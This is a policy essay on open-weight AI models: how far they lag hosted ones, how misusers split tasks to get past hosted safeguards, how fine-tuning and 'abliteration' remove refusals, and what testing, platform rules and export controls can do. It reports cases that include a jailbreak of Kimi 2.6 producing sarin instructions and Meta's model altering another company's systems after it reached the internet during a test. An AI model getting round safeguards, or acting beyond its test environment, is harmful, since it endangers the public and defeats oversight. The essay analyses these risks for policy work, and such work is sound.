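The lag in biology is also much less certain than the lag in hacking. AISI says its results don't carry over to other capabilities. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind, but its test tasks leave out the laboratory work. An open-weight model could match a hosted one on such tasks and still be much less useful for solving problems in the laboratory, such as cultures that keep dying.

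### Whether the lag makes hosted safeguards pointless

People who think open-weight models can replace hosted ones can point to how quickly GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but by the end of the summer anyone with the right hardware could run a comparable model with hardly any safeguards. The restriction delayed criminals who were willing to wait by a few months. Meanwhile, defenders outside the trusted access programmes faced refusals, and some, like Hugging Face, found the open-weight model more useful. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can later stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous capabilities.

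The opposing argument is that a short lag makes the months before open-weight models catch up more valuable. While only hosted models have a capability, their providers decide who can use it, and the fewest defenders are ready for it. AISI calls the lag preparation time for this reason. Before GLM-5.3, Project Glasswing's partners could look for flaws with a model that few attackers could match.

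Events in 2026 support the second view for hacking. The Chrome tests found a very large difference between the best hosted models and the best open-weight model in July, and Mozilla's experience shows that a defender can use even a single month well. This case is much harder to make for phishing emails, or any other task that open-weight models already do competently.

A provider should probably review its safeguards as open-weight models catch up. Once a criminal can get the same exploit from GLM-5.3, a refusal by Claude barely hinders him but still hinders an honest security tester as much as before. The provider might do better to answer and keep monitoring, since some criminals will use the hosted model out of convenience and reveal themselves. It should be slower to relax safeguards in biology, where the evidence that open-weight models have caught up is weak and a mistake could be far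 worse.

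## What evasion implies for the release of open-weight models

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still change its mind, and a government can still set conditions. People draw at least three conclusions about this decision from the evidence on evasion:

- Hosted safeguards leak, so publishing weights adds little risk.
- Misuse is hard to stop even with monitoring, so publishing removes what protection remains.
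- People use models in combination, so developers and governments should judge a release by what it enables alongside hosted models.

All of them depend on how much uplift the published model would give over the best alternative.

### Comparing a leaking barrier with none

Publishing a model's weights removes the safeguard on hosted access without replacing it, so a safeguard that fails half the time should be compared with having none, rather than with a perfect one. To judge the added risk, we need to know how many more people would get dangerous help once they could download the model.

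Suppose a share *p* of the people who try to misuse a hosted model get past its controls, and a share *s* of the rest find an equal substitute. After publication, everyone who can run the model gets its help. The share who gain help because of the publication is therefore:

(1 − p) × (1 − s)

In the earlier example of 100 attempts a month, the safeguards stopped 70 percent, and half of the people they stopped found a substitute. Publishing the model would help the other half, who account for 35 percent of all attempts. If the safeguards stopped only 20 percent and half of those people still found a substitute, publication would help with 10 percent of attempts. If the safeguards stopped 70 percent but 95 percent of those people could already download an equally good model, it would help with only 3.5 percent.

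Releasing a model's weights adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable model, however well hosted safeguards work. Release can add a lot of risk if the model would be the first of its kind that anyone can download, even when hosted safeguards often fail. The argument that release adds little risk because people can evade those safeguards assumes that nearly everyone who wants to misuse the model can already do so.

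The formula also gives equal weight to all help. Brown and colleagues found that people who split a task to get it past a hosted model often get worse answers than people who can ask directly. A published model with its refusals removed would answer the direct question. Novices, who are bad at splitting tasks, would probably gain the most from such a model.

### What publication takes away

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite conclusion. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them.

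*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of a host withdrawing a faulty update. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading their own copies, more than three million times a month.

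A developer may not learn that something is wrong. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6. Mindgard says the model gave instructions for making sarin and then wrote itself a less restricted assistant. Mindgard told Moonshot but got no reply. No outsider appears to have checked whether the instructions would work. If Moonshot fixed the problem, the fix would reach only people who chose to download the new version.

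But this argument against publishing weights is weaker if hosted monitoring works badly, because publication then removes little protection. It holds only if hosted controls stop or catch a fair number of people who have no equally good substitute. That seems likely for dangerous biology, where classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, and unlikely for phishing emails.

The formula also leaves out detection, so its numbers understate the strength of the argument. Anthropic eventually caught the missile engineers in Yemen, but if they had done all the work with a downloaded model, no provider would have had a record of it.

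### Judging models in combination

An open-weight model that seems too weak to be dangerous may still be useful for splitting a task and sending the pieces to a hosted model. Testing each model separately would miss this risk.

Filtered models have a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had removed material about biological threats. It did poorly on questions about the subject unless someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A hosted model could supply much of that text in pieces that look like ordinary biology. It is unclear how much this would help someone in a real project. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model trained without material on a field searches for information about it as well as one trained with that material, though human experts search better than novices.

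Before publishing a model, a developer could test it in combination with a hosted model that has its safeguards on, then run the same test with the best open-weight model already available. If the existing pair completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and the new pair completed 46, the release would add six tasks to what the pair could do. Tested alone, the new model might complete only ten tasks and look harmless, or complete 30 and look more dangerous than it is.

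The test's result would go out of date whenever a hosted provider released a stronger model. The test also makes the open-weight developer responsible for help that a hosted company's safeguards failed to stop. This is partly justified because the hosted company can improve its safeguards later, while the open-weight developer can't take back the weights. But it also gives hosted companies an odd advantage, since their weak safeguards could count against a competitor's release.

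### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and 77 by 27 July, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic didn't sign. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

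Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including altered versions that are hard to trace. The signatories still oppose a ban, because they think defenders need models about as good as the attackers' and because outsiders can examine an open model and repair its flaws. They also argue that closed models aren't safe by default, since these can be breached or misused and may fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

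The letter's argument is therefore that the benefits of publishing, including those for defence, are worth the risk, not that publishing adds little risk. Hugging Face's experience with refusals supports the point about defenders. The remark about closed models is also true, but it shows only that hosting doesn't guarantee safety.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main concern was that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public.

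He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to respond. In a footnote that Pouladian quotes, he argued that people able to cause a catastrophe have rarely wanted to, but that a capable model could give that ability to people who do want to.

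The letter is more convincing about defence against hacking, and Amodei is more convincing about defence against biological threats. Mozilla used a new model to fix a year's worth of bugs in a month, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks called this strategy "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of stoking fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the charge. But if a powerful model failed the test, Anthropic could add safeguards and sell access to it, while a company that relies on publishing weights might have nothing to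 release. The companies behind the letter also have interests, since many of them sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on open models.

The statement doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a mandatory test. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so praising only models without such abilities leaves readers to guess what Anthropic wants done about the others. A mandatory test could become a ban on the strongest open-weight models, even though Amodei opposes banning the whole category.

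### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is neutral about a ban. He thinks open-weight AI probably can't last, but values it because it is the only AI a user can own. He would rather wait until the danger is obvious than have people who worry about AI use up their political influence on a ban now.

He reasons that governments neglect threats until something goes wrong and then react strongly. If criminals used open-weight models to cause billions of dollars of damage, the public would demand a ban long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same in biology. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a panic.

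Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attack between the small improvement and the enormous one. But he thinks AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Banning open-weight releases after the first disaster, as Alexander proposes, would stop later releases, but people would keep the model used in the disaster and every other model already published. The plan works only if those models can't do much more damage in the hands of someone more competent than the first attacker. Governments would also have to realise that the attacker had used AI, and if it ran on a private computer, investigators would have to find that computer.

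### Testing before release

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a company should have to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it then publishes the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the closed version more strictly than its open successor.

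Critics object that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples). A better answer is to remove the safeguards before the test, so that testers measure what a misuser could do with the model and its refusals hardly affect the result.

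As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. They also warn that a little extra training or more time to reason can raise a model's abilities well above its advertised level. A model that falls just below a capability threshold at release may therefore exceed it a few months later, when nobody can withdraw it. A sensible threshold would be low enough to allow for these gains.

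In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose levels of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Under their proposal, developers would publish a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Because users can remove most safeguards, that evidence would mostly have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that society can already cope with them.

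Testing doesn't help the people whom hosted filters wrongly block. Ben Pouladian, an investor in Nvidia, describes how Anthropic's filters kept interrupting him while he wrote an introduction to biotechnology. He objects that Amodei's proposals would determine which models may exist but do nothing about wrongful blocking, and he wants companies to publish their filters' thresholds and how often the filters block ordinary work. He admits that the interruptions were only an annoyance and that he finished the job. But if governments prevented the open release of capable biology models and companies strictly filtered the hosted ones, an honest biologist outside a trusted access programme could be unable to use either.

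### Releasing a model in stages

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can host the model for a limited group and watch for unexpected uses. Zhipu's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. The developer can then improve its safeguards or decide against publishing.

If people can split a task so well that the provider doesn't notice, then a hosted trial without visible misuse is weak evidence of what they will do once the weights are released. Casper and colleagues expect malicious users to have little reason to hide during a trial in which the developer deliberately lets users fine-tune a hosted model on any data. This seems too optimistic, because anyone who knows that visible misuse could delay the release has a reason to hide, and a patient user can wait for the weights.

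A trial is better at finding accidents and strange behaviour that honest users would report. It also gives defenders time to repair flaws that the model can find, but the developer decides how much time they get, and two weeks isn't long.

Some technical methods give users part of a model without publishing all of it, but none is yet a practical substitute for hosting. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant communication with the servers slows the model down. Another method ties the model to secure hardware, which many users don't have. Encrypting a model so that it can run without revealing its weights is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and leading models have many billions.

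### Safeguards inside the weights

Once people have a model's weights, only safeguards built into the weights can still work. Developers can train the model to resist changes, or filter dangerous material out of its training data. Researchers test these safeguards by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and counting the steps it takes for dangerous behaviour to appear, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

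| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning it withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, or training a model to forget | Dozens of steps | Cheap and quick to undo |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Several hundred steps in tests by other researchers | Methods that last longer tend to damage general knowledge and fluency |
| Filtering the training data | Thousands of steps | The model can use dangerous documents that someone gives it |

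The figures come from a review by Casper and colleagues, who note that inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report their models withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers break them much sooner. The figure for filtering deserves the same caution because it comes from the people who developed the method. One of them, Kyle O'Brien, also co-wrote the review.

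Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be harder, but it is unclear by how much. Only one person has to do the work, because everyone else can download the result. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to remove their refusals. Many are variants of the same few models, but a user now needs little skill to get one.

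MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was any good, which matters because removing a refusal gives the user only what the model could already produce.

Filtering the training data is more promising because removing a model's refusals doesn't recover material it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on a whole scientific field, and worse on a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. Another team found that its filter had no useful effect on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, since both use much of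 the same knowledge.

Using hosted models alongside a filtered one weakens this protection. But someone misusing them must still know what to ask for and recognise a good source, so filtering may hinder novices for much longer than it hinders trained biologists.

Resistance to fine-tuning also offers limited protection, because nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model without one, and training gets cheaper every year. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a possible improvement, but his statement includes no results.

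### Duties on hosting platforms

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites or use them through cloud companies. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety test and enforce the ban through these websites and companies. He rejects the objection that only outlaws would then have the models, pointing out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people still get them.

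The comparison with guns is weak because people can't copy a gun. Abuse images are a better comparison because, like model weights, they are files that people copy and hide. Bans have made these images much harder to find by accident and risky to share, though they still circulate. A ban on a dangerous model could likewise deter curious people and novices, but it would do less to stop a criminal group that needs only one copy.

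Someone could rename a removed model, alter it slightly and upload it again, just as a banned user can return under a new identity. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a platform recognise an altered copy. Watermarks could help too, but it is hard to make one that is difficult both to notice and to remove.

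Cloud companies may be easier to control, because the strongest models need expensive hardware that most people would have to rent. A rule that stopped these companies from running a banned model would prevent many people who downloaded it from using it. But to enforce the rule, the companies would have to inspect what their customers run, which raises the same privacy problem as monitoring requests. The rule also wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own computers.

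### Export controls

The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic could obey it by switching the models off. Once a model's weights are published, no company can do that. US export rules also generally exempt publicly available information. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

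Chips are the most obvious point of control, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Amodei argues that keeping chips from China would also indirectly reduce misuse, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. This would affect future models but not existing weights.

BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, tightened US chip controls with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It applies when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, more than a certain amount of computing power. Anyone supplying covered chips to such a data centre needs a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

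A Chinese company could also evade the rule by renting chips through an intermediary in another country, much as excluded users reach Claude through resellers. The rule covers indirect access, and exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. An intermediary with a convincing false identity might still pass these checks, but it would have to hide a very large amount of computing.

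The same rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that the government had already said it wouldn't enforce. That regulation would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, so even the broadest US attempt to control weights did not cover open-weight models.

### Rules in force in late 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a classified test of hacking ability will determine which models the government counts as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licences or advance approval, and according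 to Tech Policy Press, the May draft already included this restriction. The review may build on the voluntary tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks that CAISI already runs with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The Trump administration had finished the details of its AI framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials told companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that the review wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, The Straits Times reported in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are also exempt, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described an exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’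 models*. The government had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its exact terms.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The review covers models that a company can still patch and withdraw, and leaves out those it can't. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued against regulating AI at all, saying that any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours. That may be true of rules about particular techniques, but it is a less persuasive argument against a test of what a model can do. The government could update such a test, and will have to do so for closed models anyway.

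Little has changed for open-weight models since then. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government hadn't put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. It describes a narrower approach that includes bans on government purchases. The administration was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. On 24 November, a White House official said the administration's policy had long been "strong support for" open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

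The European Union has gone furthest in setting safety duties for open-weight models. Its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

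A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. That is sensible, but the evidence on tampering suggests that a determined user can defeat many of the safeguards a developer adds before release.

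China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected dangerous behaviour. A model could therefore comply with them and still help someone attack a foreign network.

### When the best open weights are foreign

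Any national limit on open weights faces the objection that people will download a foreign model instead. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

The objection is currently strong because Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. If the United States stopped an American company from publishing a model no better than GLM-5.3, attackers would lose almost nothing, but American businesses would lose a domestic alternative to Chinese models. Providing that alternative is one reason the administration supports open weights.

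The availability of foreign open-weight models is a much weaker argument against limiting an American release when the American model would be better than anything people can already download. Closed American models are still months ahead of the best open ones. If a company published the weights of one, foreign models wouldn't be an equal substitute until another developer caught up. Limiting the release would delay misuse until then, and possibly longer if foreign developers would otherwise have learned from the published model.

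Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. MacCarthy would start by requiring every model to pass the same review before anyone could offer it in the United States. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to comply and American negotiators something to bargain with. He thinks exempting open-weight models would give up that leverage.

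Market access would matter to a company that sells services to American customers, but one that gives its weights away may care little about the American market, and its users can download them from a server elsewhere. The Chinese government could stop such a company from publishing its weights, which the United States can't do from abroad.
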